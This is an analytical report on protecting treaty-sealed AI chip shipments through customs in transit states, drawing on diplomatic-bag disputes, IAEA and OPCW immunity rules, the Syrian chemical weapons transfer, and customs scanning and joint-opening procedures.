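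In March 2000, Zimbabwean officials at Harare airport opened a British diplomatic consignment that weighed several tonnes. Britain protested and recalled its high commissioner, the equivalent of an ambassador, for consultations. That was a serious diplomatic response, but it could not undo the opening. If officials opened a consignment of chips, a protest would likewise come too late to prevent the break in custody.

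Spain caused a similar dispute in November 2013, when its police opened British official bags at the border with Gibraltar. Britain protested and said that Spain had given an explanation. The bags' legal status was open to argument, because Gibraltar is a British territory and official mail from there does not necessarily come from an embassy. Officers at a busy crossing are unlikely to resolve such a question correctly in a few minutes, so the mark on a chip crate would have to be simple enough for them to recognise without legal advice.

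Indian customs took more care in July 2020 with a suspect consignment that had arrived at Thiruvananthapuram airport in Kerala, addressed to the consulate of the United Arab Emirates. Customs held it for several days, obtained the foreign ministry's permission, and opened it in the presence of someone from the consulate. They found about 30 kilograms of gold hidden in ordinary goods. Investigators arrested a former consulate employee, and the Emirates denied that the mission was involved. Indian officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the consignment was diplomatic baggage, but the procedure resembled the consular rule, and the Emirates could accept the result. The wait would have been a problem for chips unless someone could show that the crates had stayed shut throughout.

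### Could chips count as articles for official use?

No treaty defines "articles intended for official use". Denza says that the sending state's own regulations decide what qualifies, taking import and export laws into account, and that bulky items such as photocopiers and cipher machines may be included. *Status of the diplomatic courier and the diplomatic bag* (1989), the International Law Commission's commentary on its final draft, lists coding equipment, rubber stamps, wireless equipment, medals, films and works of art. Mexico took a narrower view in 1961, when it told its diplomats that goods they could buy commercially, including office equipment, did not belong in the bag even if an embassy would use them.

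Chips for an embassy's own computers would probably qualify under the broader view. The 256 chips in the shipment to State B would not, because they belong to a company that will run them in a commercial data centre. State A could argue that the shipment is official because it carries out an arms control agreement. But Article 27 refers to how the bag's contents will be used, and the company would use the chips the same way whether or not inspectors had sealed the crates. Article 27's wider purpose is to protect a diplomatic mission's communications, and the company's data centre is not part of a mission.

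Most advanced AI chips are first shipped from Taiwan, where most governments, including those of the United States and China, have no embassy. These governments would find it hard to present a crate packed there as mail between an embassy and its government. Treaty seals and inspectors' instruments have a better claim to official status than the chips do, and may already be protected by the law on international organisations.

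### What if a treaty declared that they do?

The parties to an AI agreement could declare that all treaty-sealed chips count as official articles, but this would not bind State T unless it accepted the declaration. If it did, its officers would lose the right to open a class of valuable commercial freight, whatever they suspected was inside.

A dishonest government could then send undeclared chips under the same mark as declared ones, and one crate would be enough for an illegal cluster. Drug traffickers would have a reason to copy the mark, and companies would press governments to apply it to goods unrelated to the agreement. Foreign ministries would also worry about their own mail, because a hub that had found contraband in one protected crate might start scanning or delaying every diplomatic bag. Article 47 lets states respond to a restrictive reading of the convention with one of their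 own.

Treaty-sealed crates need not share the diplomatic bag's main weakness, which is that only the sender knows what is inside. The Commission conceded in its 1989 commentary that none of the existing conventions offers a "viable solution to the problem of verifiability". The verification body would count the chips before the crate was closed. Before departure, it could send State T a declaration listing the route, the number of crates, their weights and the seal numbers. Officers would check the arriving crates against the declaration, and a crate that did not match would have no protection, just as Dikko's crate had none without its seals. A distinctive mark would also separate chip crates from diplomatic mail, so that a scandal over one would do less damage to the other.

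These measures would work well against traffickers, who would need to forge a seal and get a false entry into the verification body's records. They would help less if a government had deceived the inspectors at the packaging plant, because the papers and seals would be in order. State T might still have good intelligence that something was wrong, but full inviolability would prevent it from acting on that intelligence. Challenge and return would at least let it refuse the crate.

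Governments could also keep using ordinary diplomatic bags. State A could already label a crate of 32 chips as embassy equipment and send it through State T without telling a verification body. Parties to a chip agreement would have to promise not to do this, and the body would have to catch violations at the factory, where it could notice that 32 chips had left without a declared destination.

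## How do arms control inspectorates get sealed equipment and samples through customs?

International inspectors have sent sealed equipment and samples across borders for decades. Each inspectorate's treaties protect these packages, mostly without calling them diplomatic bags. A verification body for AI chips could reasonably ask for the same protection for its seals, readers and cameras. Protecting the chips would be harder, because companies or governments would own them, and the existing rules mainly protect what an inspectorate owns or carries.

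### What the IAEA asks of customs

The IAEA ships equipment from its headquarters and regional offices to the countries it inspects, and samples of nuclear material travel the other way. In a guide to facilitating its verification work, the IAEA (2014) asks national nuclear authorities to agree procedures with customs so that these shipments clear "without charging duties or requiring inspection". The guide has no legal force. The IAEA acknowledges in it that slow clearance can delay an inspection, for example when a customs office tries to charge duty on the inspectors' instruments.

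One state, which the guide doesn't name, has dealt with the problem through binding protocols between customs, the foreign ministry, the atomic energy authority, universities and other organisations, which set out what each must do. The customs office at the airport keeps a copy of each protocol, and the nuclear authority sends it an up-to-date list of the inspectors assigned to the country. The guide also recommends that customs officers contact the nuclear authority directly if they are unsure about an inspector's luggage. This modest measure would suit chips well, because an officer in State T who had never seen a treaty seal would have someone to call before cutting it.

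The people who receive a package can also open it by mistake. In another of the guide's examples, a national authority helps a nuclear facility write instructions for its receiving department before any equipment arrives. They cover the need to keep the delivery unopened, where to store it and what will happen to it when the inspectors come. State B's data centre would need similar instructions for its loading dock, because a technician there could break a treaty seal that had stayed intact in transit.

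All this advice is for countries where the inspectors work, whose governments have accepted inspections and usually want them to go smoothly. But an airport where the equipment only changes aircraft may have no protocol and no reason to write one.

Few disputes over IAEA freight at customs have become public. Governments have complained more openly about what the equipment might do once installed. After saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iran suggested that they might have used the agency's cameras, and the agency firmly denied it. That December, before installing replacements, the agency agreed to let Iran's security and judicial authorities examine a sample camera in the presence of its inspectors. Iran could study the design without handling the cameras the inspectors would later rely on. A transit state worried about the electronics in a treaty seal could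 ask for a sample on the same terms.

### Immunity from search

The IAEA's legal protection comes from a treaty, its *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959). Section 4 makes the agency's property and assets "immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference". The immunity applies wherever the property is and whoever holds it, so a camera is still protected when the agency hands it to an airline. Section 4 has no exception for property that customs officers find suspicious.

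Section 8(b) exempts the agency from customs duties, and from import and export prohibitions and restrictions, on articles for its official use. If the agency imports an article duty-free, it may sell the article in that country only on terms agreed with the government.

Section 11 gives the agency's sealed bags the same immunities as diplomatic bags, but only for correspondence and other official communications, so a crate of radiation detectors has to be protected under section 4 instead. Section 11 also lets a state and the agency agree on security precautions, and such an agreement would be a natural place to settle whether an airport may X-ray the bags.

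Officials also may not seize inspectors' personal baggage while the inspectors are travelling to or from an inspection, to the extent that their work requires this protection. The clause covers seizure but not search, so agency ownership is again the better protection for an instrument in a suitcase.

### Which countries are bound?

The agreement binds only the IAEA members that have accepted it. The IAEA's status list, *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), shows 100 parties on 28 March 2025, when Burkina Faso joined. Parties on the chip routes include South Korea (since 1962), Japan (1963), Singapore (1973), Mexico (1983) and China (1984). The list shows no acceptance by the United States, France, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, and Taiwan does not appear on it.

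Some parties accepted the agreement with reservations, which the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank reproduces in *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Most concern matters such as the taxes and immunities of local staff. Chile's reservation affects section 4 by allowing it to expropriate the agency's property on grounds of public importance or national interest. China, Russia and several others refuse to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes under the agreement unless they consent. If Chinese customs searched a crate of the agency's equipment, the agency would have a good legal complaint but could not take it to that court without China's consent.

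Countries outside the 1959 agreement still have obligations. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's checks on their nuclear material, known as safeguards. The agency negotiates these safeguards agreements from a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). Under paragraph 10, a state that has not joined the 1959 agreement must give the agency whatever privileges it needs to do its work effectively, and should not end up in a more favourable position than the states that joined.

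Paragraph 10 applies to almost every state without nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, only four of these 188 states (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan) lacked a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates therefore owe the agency something close to the protection in the 1959 agreement. The United States and France, which have nuclear weapons, have separate arrangements with the agency.

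The wording may not cover transit, however. Paragraph 10 covers the agency's functions "under the Agreement", meaning the safeguards agreement with that state. If the agency's equipment changed aircraft in Kuala Lumpur on its way to an inspection in Indonesia, Malaysia could argue that the inspection had nothing to do with its own agreement. A state that had accepted the 1959 agreement could not make this argument, because section 4 protects the agency's property wherever it is.

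### Whose property is in the crate?

Section 4 protects the agency's property, but the chips in a sealed crate still belong to the company, so a chip agreement that copied the section word for word could still leave them unprotected.

The verification body would own the treaty seals, however. Section 4 prohibits any interference with the agency's property, not only searches. If State T had accepted an equivalent clause, an officer who cut a treaty seal would arguably be damaging protected property, even though the crate belonged to someone else.

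Relying heavily on this argument would be unwise. The clause would not stop an officer from getting into the crate without touching the seal. State T could also reply that if a seal made its container immune, an inspectorate could exempt any cargo from customs control by attaching a seal to it. Governments probably did not intend that when they agreed to protect an organisation's equipment.

Section 1 of the IAEA's 1959 agreement offers a more promising route. For the purposes of section 4, it defines "property and assets" to include property that the agency has in its custody or administers to carry out its statutory functions, even if the agency does not own it. A chip agreement could borrow this definition, and the verification body could then take custody of the crates for the journey.

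To claim custody in this sense, the verification body would probably have to become the shipper, because fitting a seal is not enough. It would hire the carriers, put its own name on the air waybill and get a receipt when it handed over the crates at the data centre. The carriers could still transport the crates, because the immunity applies whoever holds the goods.

The company would keep title to the chips but would take on a new risk. Section 3 gives the IAEA immunity from legal process unless the agency waives it. If a verification body with the same immunity lost a crate or let it get wet, the company could not sue unless the body waived its immunity, and an insurer would want to know who bore the risk on $8 million of hardware.

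State T would also object that the crates were ordinary commercial freight until the paperwork changed, and that they were still going to a commercial data centre. Customs might accept the new paperwork for a few shipments a year, but would be unlikely to accept it for a large share of the world's AI chips.

Custody would not remove the permit problem either. The exemption from import and export restrictions in section 8(b) covers articles that the agency moves for its own official use, but the company would be using the chips. State T could therefore be barred from searching the crates but still entitled to demand a transit permit for their contents.

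The IAEA made transit agreements with Russia and China to bring low-enriched uranium to its reserve in Kazakhstan, which it keeps for countries whose supply of reactor fuel fails. The first delivery arrived in October 2019. Russia and China had already accepted the 1959 agreement on the agency's general immunity, in 1966 and 1984 respectively. But immunity from search doesn't settle the permits, security and routes needed to move a container of uranium across a large country. Chip shipments would need similar arrangements.

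### How safeguarded nuclear material travels

Nuclear material resembles the chips more closely than the IAEA's equipment does, because companies and governments own it and the agency only keeps account of it. Paragraphs 91 to 97 of the IAEA's standard safeguards text cover the movement of nuclear material between countries.

The exporting state must notify the agency of any transfer above one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the threshold is 400 kilograms at 5 percent enrichment but only about 1.2 kilograms at 90 percent. Smaller shipments to the same country count together if they fall within three months. A chip agreement would need a similar rule, because otherwise a company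 could send 15 H100s at a time and never exceed the limit of 16.

The exporting state normally has to give notice at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The notice identifies the material, its destination, the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which the receiving state takes responsibility for it. Inspectors can then visit, measure the material if possible, and seal it. The exporting state can also ask them to apply seals, perhaps to protect itself from blame if something later goes missing.

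Paragraph 93 adds that nothing the agency does or plans to do may delay the transfer. If the inspectors can't get there in time, the material leaves without their seals. Likewise, the importing state tells the agency when and where it expects to unpack the material, and inspectors may come and check it, but they may not delay the unpacking.

Those rules would be too weak for chips. Under the MIRI draft, the verification body would have to approve each transfer in advance, so a crate could not lawfully leave the plant before inspectors had sealed it. The body would also need the crates to stay shut at the data centre until its staff arrived.

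The agency does not need to monitor the journey closely because it relies on measurements at both ends. The sender states how much material is in a batch, the receiver measures it, and the state has to review any gap between the figures, called a "shipper/receiver difference". Small gaps are normal because no two instruments weigh uranium powder in exactly the same way. Chips can be counted exactly, so measurement error could not explain a missing chip, but a count would not rule out tampering or copying.

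#### No duties for the transit state

Paragraph 91 divides responsibility for the material between the exporting and importing states, which agree on a handover point no later than the material's arrival. A state does not become responsible "merely by reason of the fact" that the material is crossing its territory, airspace or territorial waters, or travelling on its ships or aircraft. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) confirms that transit states do not have to report anything about the transfer.

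This rule is sensible because two states already answer for the shipment, and involving a third would add paperwork without adding any measurements. A country might also refuse to let nuclear material through if that made it answerable for cargo it had never seen.

The rule is almost useless, though, for a custody break in State T. Paragraph 97 requires a special report if the material seems to be lost or badly delayed, but the 2016 guidance treats this as a task for the exporting or importing state, so State T's customs could open a crate without having to tell the IAEA. State A would have nothing to report unless it heard from the airline. The IAEA expects such reports within 72 hours, and by then the crates could already be in the data centre.

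The responsibility in paragraph 91 also covers only safeguards. It does not affect customs law, and nothing in paragraphs 91 to 97 stops a transit state from examining a package. Officers avoid opening nuclear cargo mostly because it is dangerous. Under the IAEA's transport safety regulations, customs may inspect the contents of a radioactive package only where there are adequate means of controlling radiation exposure and qualified people are present. Officers who have a package opened must ensure that it is restored to its original condition before it travels on. These rules exist to protect health, but they also rule out a casual inspection by whoever is on shift. A shipment of processors would not have this protection, because it is safe to open.

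### The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for transit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further by dealing with transit directly. Its inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, often carry samples that could show whether a government has lied, so the samples need to get home untouched. The rules are in Part II of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

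Paragraph 11(d) makes the samples and approved equipment that inspectors carry inviolable, subject to the convention's other provisions, and exempts them from customs duties. Paragraph 12 extends this protection to other parties' territory that the team crosses on its way, where the inspectors themselves have the privileges of diplomats in transit. Paragraph 19 requires those parties to facilitate the team's passage. Nearly every country has joined the convention, so a team can usually plan a route along which these protections always apply. An AI chip agreement might begin with only a handful of members, which could make such routes harder to find.

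Both paragraphs apply to things "carried by" members of the inspection team. That wording clearly covers a sample case on an inspector's lap, but probably not crates in the hold of a different aircraft. If a chip agreement kept this wording, an escort who flew with the crates would do more than witness the shipment, because her presence could determine whether the crates had any protection at all.

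Despite this inviolability, paragraph 29 of the convention lets the inspected state examine the team's equipment at the point of entry, in front of the inspectors, to confirm the identity of each item. The OPCW must attach documents and devices showing that it has approved the equipment. The state can keep out any item that lacks them or doesn't match its approved description. The check must fit within the time limits for the inspection, so officers can't use it to stall.

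The check is quick partly because all the parties approve the list of permitted equipment beforehand, and because the OPCW keeps the items in its own custody and protects them against unauthorised alteration. An officer at the airport can compare an instrument with a description that the officer's own government has already accepted. An advance declaration of the seals and contents would let State T's officers check a chip shipment in the same way.

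Paragraph 29 gives this right to the inspected state and does not mention transit states. That makes sense for chemical inspections, because an instrument with a hidden function could be used to steal secrets at the inspected site but could do very little in transit. The sealed case is also small and leaves the transit state by the next morning. A chip shipment would be worth millions, and the transit state's own export control officers might have orders to look for such goods. The state would almost certainly want a right to check the shipment, and the procedure in paragraph 29 is a good place to start, provided the check is limited to the outside of the crate unless both sides agree to go further.

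The annex also allows the OPCW to use its own or chartered aircraft where scheduled flights are too slow. The inspected state issues a standing diplomatic clearance number, approves the flight plan at least three hours before departure from the last airfield, and provides parking, security and fuel on arrival. A verification body could avoid some transit stops by chartering a direct flight from State A to State B under similar terms. A charter would be expensive for eight crates but sensible for a full planeload.

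### Syria's chemicals at Gioia Tauro

Governments have also moved a large, dangerous cargo through a third country as part of a disarmament operation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during a civil war, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients. Destroying them in Syria was too risky, so the United States offered to neutralise the most dangerous ones at sea aboard the *Cape Ray*, a government-owned ship. Other ships would carry these chemicals out of Syria, and the operation needed a port where they could be transferred to the *Cape Ray*.

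The first obstacle was that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, which would have prohibited much of the plan for Syria's chemical weapons. In September 2013, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which authorised UN members to acquire, transport, transfer and destroy those weapons.

Italy offered a port and in January 2014 named Gioia Tauro, a large container terminal in the south. Local mayors complained that nobody had consulted them. The government promised that the containers would go from ship to ship and not be stored on land.

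Inspectors from a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations checked the chemicals at the Syrian port of Latakia before loading. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships then carried them out under naval escort. The last consignment left Syria on 23 June. On 2 July, crews at Gioia Tauro moved 78 containers from the Danish ship *Ark Futura* to the *Cape Ray* within a day. The containers held about 600 tonnes of chemicals, including mustard agent and an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. Italy supplied the port and its security. The *Cape Ray* returned to sea, where its crew neutralised the chemicals by mid-August while OPCW inspectors on board verified the work.

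Governments kept the cargo under guard from the Syrian coast onwards, so the operation did not depend on seals as a chip shipment would. The containers never spent a night in a warehouse under another authority's control. Italian officials had no wish to look inside them and good reason to get them out of the port by evening.

Custody was also easier because the chemicals were going to be destroyed. It mattered if any went missing, but hardly mattered if anyone tampered with the rest. Chips are going to be used, possibly for years, so tampering would matter too.

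Gioia Tauro shows that a state will let a very sensitive cargo change ships in its territory if it knows about the cargo months ahead and has agreed how long it will stay. Chip shipments could benefit from the same planning, but not every consignment could have a Security Council resolution and a naval escort, as that cargo did.

### What works for bulk commercial cargo?

The inspectorates' methods would work best for small items that a verification body sends, such as unused treaty seals. If someone opened a box of seals on the way to the packaging plant and copied their markings, every crate later closed with those seals would be in doubt. The box would belong to the verification body and could travel with an inspector, so both section 4 of the IAEA's agreement and the rules for OPCW equipment provide a model for it.

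Protection for samples could be just as useful. If inspectors in State B found the fifth crate open and wanted a specialist laboratory in another country to examine two of the 32 chips for implants, an inspector could carry the two chips there by hand. Under a clause modelled on paragraph 12 of the OPCW's rules, no customs officer on the way could lawfully open the case. Governments would probably accept this, because two chips are of little use to a smuggler and the trips would be rare. The owner would have to agree to give up the chips temporarily, or the treaty would have to require the owner to do so.

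Customs officials risk little by granting protection on that scale, because few people want to buy used IAEA cameras and the agency sends its equipment in small quantities to officials who are expecting it. AI chips are easy to sell and several governments restrict their export, so wrongly clearing a shipment of them could do much more harm than wrongly clearing a box of detectors.

A transit state also has less reason to help with chip shipments than most countries have to help the IAEA. A country that delays the IAEA's instruments may be delaying an inspection that would have cleared it of suspicion, and most countries at some point need the inspectors to succeed. State T gets no comparable benefit from a crate travelling from State A to State B. The nuclear rules avoid this problem because they place no obligations on transit states. For chips, the verification body would have to ask State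 T at least to notify it promptly whenever an officer opened a crate.

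## Can customs be satisfied without breaking the treaty seal?

Customs officers read the paperwork, score the risk and sometimes scan the goods, and most goods then move on unopened. A treaty seal on a crate fails only when someone opens the crate, so the aim is to answer customs' questions before anyone needs to open it.

### The order of an inspection

Customs usually reviews cargo data first, then scans selected shipments, and unpacks containers last. *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes this order for sea cargo entering the US. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) must receive data on the cargo 24 hours before a ship loads it at a foreign port. Analysts use the data to identify high-risk shipments, which officers may scan on arrival. If the image shows an anomaly, the container may go to an examination station, where officers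 unpack it, seize any contraband and release the rest.

The table below applies that order to the airport in State T and adds sampling and detention, which customs law also allows. It assumes the eight crates travel inside one outer container.

| Step | What officers do | Treaty seals on the crates |
|---|---|---|
| Advance data | Read the description, weight, route, sender and receiver | Intact |
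| Risk scoring | Compare the data with risk rules and intelligence | Intact |
| Document check | Match waybill, permits and seal numbers | Intact |
| Scan | X-ray, weigh or check for radiation | Intact |
| Opening the outer container | Count the crates and look around them | Intact, but within reach |
| Opening a crate | Lift the lid and look at the chips | **Broken** |
| Sampling | Take a chip away for testing | Broken, with a chip missing |
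| Detention | Hold the crates, at any stage | Intact if nobody opens a crate, but under customs' sole control |

A shipper can lower the risk score in advance by joining a trusted-trader scheme. In the US scheme, companies that meet minimum security standards can receive reduced scrutiny or faster processing. GAO reported in January 2026 that members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. A carrier working for the verification body could join similar schemes along the route. Membership makes an inspection less likely but doesn't rule one out.

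### Security screening for air cargo

Crates sent by air also go through bomb screening, which is separate from customs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, notes in *Moving Air Cargo Globally* that attackers have hidden explosive and incendiary devices in consignments. In October 2010, bombs concealed in printer cartridges left Yemen as air freight. Police at East Midlands airport in Britain missed one in their first search and found it only in a second. Screeners therefore have good reason to be suspicious of boxed electronics.

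Screeners can inspect a shipment with X-rays, dogs, explosive-trace swabs, or a hand search. A hand search would break the treaty seal, and screeners may resort to one if the other methods are inconclusive. Thick metal heat sinks can make an X-ray image too dark to read. An active seal could also raise suspicion, because a battery wired to a circuit board can look like part of a bomb. The verification body should give screeners pictures of the seal beforehand, and the plant should pack the chips in a single layer.

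Finishing the screening before the seals go on would be better still. Air cargo rules commonly let an approved business apply security controls early and then protect the consignment until loading. ICAO calls the procedures that keep such cargo secure a "chain of custody", and a consignment security declaration records the cargo's security status. An approved agent could screen the open crates at the packaging plant in State A while the inspectors were still there. Air freight is already routinely screened early, so the treaty seal would be the only new step.

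This chain of custody is a weaker standard than continuity of knowledge. It is meant to keep bombs out of the cargo, and a handler who photographed a circuit board would not endanger the flight. State T might also screen the crates again. ICAO notes that governments have introduced new measures for high-risk cargo and for transfer cargo, which changes aircraft on the way. If the airline still had doubts, it could refuse to load the crates, which would then sit in State T's warehouse with their seals intact until the sender found another carrier.

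### The odds of a random opening

If customs chose containers at random, the risk would be easy to calculate. Suppose a container passes through two transit customs offices, and each opens 2 percent of containers. The chance that at least one office opens it is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 percent.

A convoy of 20 containers goes through 40 such draws. The probability that all 20 stay closed is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent, so the chance of at least one opening is about 55 percent. The average is 0.8 openings per convoy, so an operator sending one convoy a month should expect nine or ten openings a year. For the eight crates in State T, with one office drawing crates individually at the same rate, the chance of at least one opening is about 15 percent.

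The 2 percent figure has some support. *Crime in a box* (2014), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that customs services physically inspect less than 2 percent of the world's containers. A more recent statement, EU Global Threats' *EU, WCO and UNODC launch joint action to strengthen container control* (2026), says only that they inspect "a fraction". The UN figure seems to cover a container's whole journey, so applying it separately at two offices probably overstates the average risk. Applied once per container, it gives at most a 33 percent chance that customs will open at least one container in a convoy of 20.

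The calculation also treats each container's selection as independent, but officers may select a whole consignment at once. If all 20 containers travelled on one declaration and each office opened either all of them or none, the chance of any opening would fall back to 3.96 percent. The average would still be 0.8 containers opened per convoy, because each selection, though rare, would break custody of all 20.

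A bigger problem is that customs mostly doesn't select cargo at random. In January 2026, GAO reported that CBP's performance requirements for its scanning systems include inspecting 100 percent of containerized cargo designated as high-risk. A US statute in govinfo's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* requires that every high-risk container from abroad unloaded at a US seaport be "scanned or searched" before it leaves the port. If State T had a similar rule and rated AI chips as high-risk, customs would almost certainly scan the shipment, and the chance that they opened it would depend on what the image showed.

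The lottery model does not describe a hostile inspection, because an intelligence service chooses which crate to open. The model can still help the verification body notice a suspicious pattern. If State T normally opened 2 percent of containers at random and then opened five in a convoy of 20, random selection would open five or more only about once in 26,000 convoys. But a careful service would open only one, which would not stand out because random inspections would open at least one container in about a third of convoys.

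### Treaty seals on inner packages

Treaty seals on the crates would let officers search the outer container for drugs, weapons or undeclared boxes without a custody break, as in a TIR container. Officers already do something similar with ordinary freight when they open a container and leave the manufacturer's boxes closed. Using treaty seals this way for AI chips is still a proposal.

The seals could go on trays inside each crate instead of on the crate itself. A crate might hold four trays of eight chips, each tray under a clear cover that shows signs of tampering. An officer could then lift the crate's lid, count 32 chips and read their serial numbers through the covers. The IAEA already uses tamper-indicating enclosures to protect its inspection equipment. For servers, the enclosure could stay on after delivery and protect the hardware in the data centre. Baker and colleagues list designing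 and manufacturing suitable tamper-proof server enclosures as an open challenge, so the server version may take years.

Placing the seal deeper inside the shipment reduces secrecy somewhat. Someone could photograph whatever was visible through a clear cover, or spend an hour studying the seal. An opaque cover over the circuit boards, with a window for the serial numbers, would limit what could be photographed but would give a smuggler somewhere to hide things.

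More seals also mean more accidental breaks. If rough handling broke 1 percent of seals on each journey, a shipment with eight seals would have about an 8 percent chance of at least one false alarm. With a seal on each of 32 trays, the chance would be about 28 percent. Each broken seal would leave the verification body unsure about only eight chips instead of 32, but it would have to investigate far more often. Sealing the crates is probably the better starting point, with sealed trays for routes where customs often opens crates.

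### What a scan can and cannot show

Scanning is the most practiced remedy. US officers scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025, a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) official said in Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026). But the Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* (2016) reported that CBP imaged only about 5 percent of containers on ships with X-rays or gamma rays. CBP opened a container if the image suggested danger or did not match the manifest.

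For the crates in State T, an image that matches the declaration might therefore be enough to end the inspection. Officers would see whether a crate held trays of processors or something else, such as guns or bags of powder. The verification body could help by scanning each crate at the plant and sending State T a reference image. Officers would then compare two images instead of identifying 32 unfamiliar objects, although a different machine or angle could produce a false mismatch.

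The choice of scanner determines how much detail officers can see. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report* distinguishes small systems for baggage, mail and parts of a cargo from large ones for vehicles and railcars. A machine built to scan a lorry resolves details of a few millimetres at best. It could show an empty slot in a tray but would probably miss a small implant on a circuit board. A machine for single packages gives a sharper picture, so officers should take the crates out of the container and scan them one by one.

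Ordinary scans cannot distinguish a working chip from a good dummy. X-rays show shape and density, and a failed chip has the same shape and density as a working one. An empty casing might stand out unless someone had filled it with suitable metal. This limitation matters less to customs, which mainly checks that the crate holds no contraband and matches its papers.

Limited scanner resolution also protects the chip's design. Features inside an advanced chip are measured in nanometres, around 100,000 times smaller than anything a cargo scanner can resolve. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland have used X-rays to image the wiring inside chips at that scale, but they needed a particle accelerator and a sample about a hundredth of a millimetre wide. A sharp airport scan is a greater risk to the treaty seal than to the circuit boards, because anyone who buys the product can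 study the boards, while the seal has to be hard to copy.

Weighing is cheaper and reveals almost nothing confidential. If the declaration gives each crate's weight to the nearest 100 grams, an officer can detect a missing chip as long as the chip and its packaging weigh clearly more than that. Weighing would not catch a thief who left a dummy of the same weight. CBP also checks every container that enters by land or sea for radiation, and new chips should not set off the alarm. A clean reading would provide no information about the chips, but it would help rule out smuggled nuclear material, though heavy shielding could hide such material from the detector.

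Scanners also break down. GAO found that CBP's large systems were available 90 percent of the time on average in fiscal year 2024, against a target of 95 percent. If State T's only suitable scanner were out of order, an officer with a flight to clear might open the crate instead. The verification body should therefore ask about a backup scanner when it chooses an airport.

### Clearing the crates before they leave

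State T could also send its officers to the packaging plant in State A. They would watch the count, look inside every crate and check the serial numbers before the inspectors fitted the treaty seals. State T's customs would learn more this way than from a scan, and the verification body would lose nothing.

The Container Security Initiative is a partial precedent. The United States set it up in January 2002 to look for weapons of mass destruction in containers before they sailed, and by September 2024 it covered 61 foreign seaports, according to GAO. US officers at these ports do not open containers themselves, but they can ask the host country to scan one and, if the image is worrying, to examine it physically. If the host declines, the officers can issue a "do not load" order or flag the container for inspection on arrival.

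Scanning containers abroad has had mixed results. An older GAO review, reported in FreightWaves' *GAO identifies gains, deficiencies in CSI program*, found that most high-risk containers were still scanned only after reaching the United States. In 2007, Congress ordered that all US-bound containers be scanned abroad. According to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, the Department of Homeland Security waived the deadline after warning of legal, diplomatic and technical obstacles at hundreds of ports where it had no jurisdiction.

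Cost was another obstacle. CBO estimated that full scanning at all 453 foreign ports that load US-bound containers would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years. It also warned that other countries might demand the same scanning of American exports.

Those obstacles would be much smaller for AI chips, which ship from only a few places. Even at $220 a container, the top of CBO's range, scanning would cost almost nothing compared with $8 million of chips. The main expense would be stationing officers at the plant or flying them in, and a plant whose shipments used several transit states might have to host officers from each. State A would also have to admit foreign officials to a commercially sensitive factory, where they could learn about things other than the crates. It might prefer to let them watch from a packing room near the airport.

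Existing programmes link an exporting country with the destination country. Applying the method to a transit state, which has no use for the goods, is still a proposal. The method also works only if the crates follow the planned route. If fog diverted the aircraft to another country, officers there would not have been at the plant. Even State T's officers might insist on a second look if they received new intelligence after departure.

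### How a joint opening would work

Sometimes paperwork and scans will not be enough, perhaps because an image shows a dense object that nobody can explain. Customs can then look inside during a joint opening. This breaks the treaty seal, but an inspector who watches throughout can preserve continuity of knowledge.

No agreement sets out this procedure for AI chips. A workable version might go as follows:

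1. Customs moves the crate to a locked room and calls the verification body's duty officer. Both sides seal the door if the inspector can't come at once.
2. The inspector checks every face of the crate, photographs the old seal and downloads its log if it has one.
3. Customs states what it wants to examine. Both sides start a continuous video recording and note the time.
4. The inspector removes the seal. A trained handler wearing an earthing strap lifts out only the trays that customs needs to see, since static electricity can damage a chip.
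5. The two sides count the chips and compare every serial number with the plant's list. If an object looks wrong, they scan it separately before anyone takes it apart.
6. The handler repacks the crate, and the inspector fits a new treaty seal before anyone leaves the room. Both sides sign a record of the times, the people present and the new seal number.

Parts of the procedure are familiar. Customs rules already allow a sender's representative to attend an examination, chemical weapons inspectors are present when a state checks their equipment, and IAEA inspectors routinely replace seals during their own inspections. But the full procedure is untested in a transit warehouse, where it would involve another country's customs service and keep an airline waiting.

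Waiting for an inspector is likely to cause the most trouble. If the nearest one is a day away, the crates will miss their flight and spend a night where the verification body least wants them. An inspector based near a busy hub could arrive within an hour or two, but the cost makes sense only if many shipments pass through. Watching by video would be quicker, but a remote inspector can see only what the camera shows and can't feel whether a screw is loose. Remote attendance would therefore reduce the doubt but not fully preserve continuity of knowledge.

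The recording also creates a risk, because a clear video of the boards would be useful to a spy. To reduce that risk, the cameras could follow people's hands from a distance while the inspector reads out serial numbers. A skilled officer might still palm a chip or attach something tiny, so the final count and a scan of the closed crate would be worth the extra minutes.

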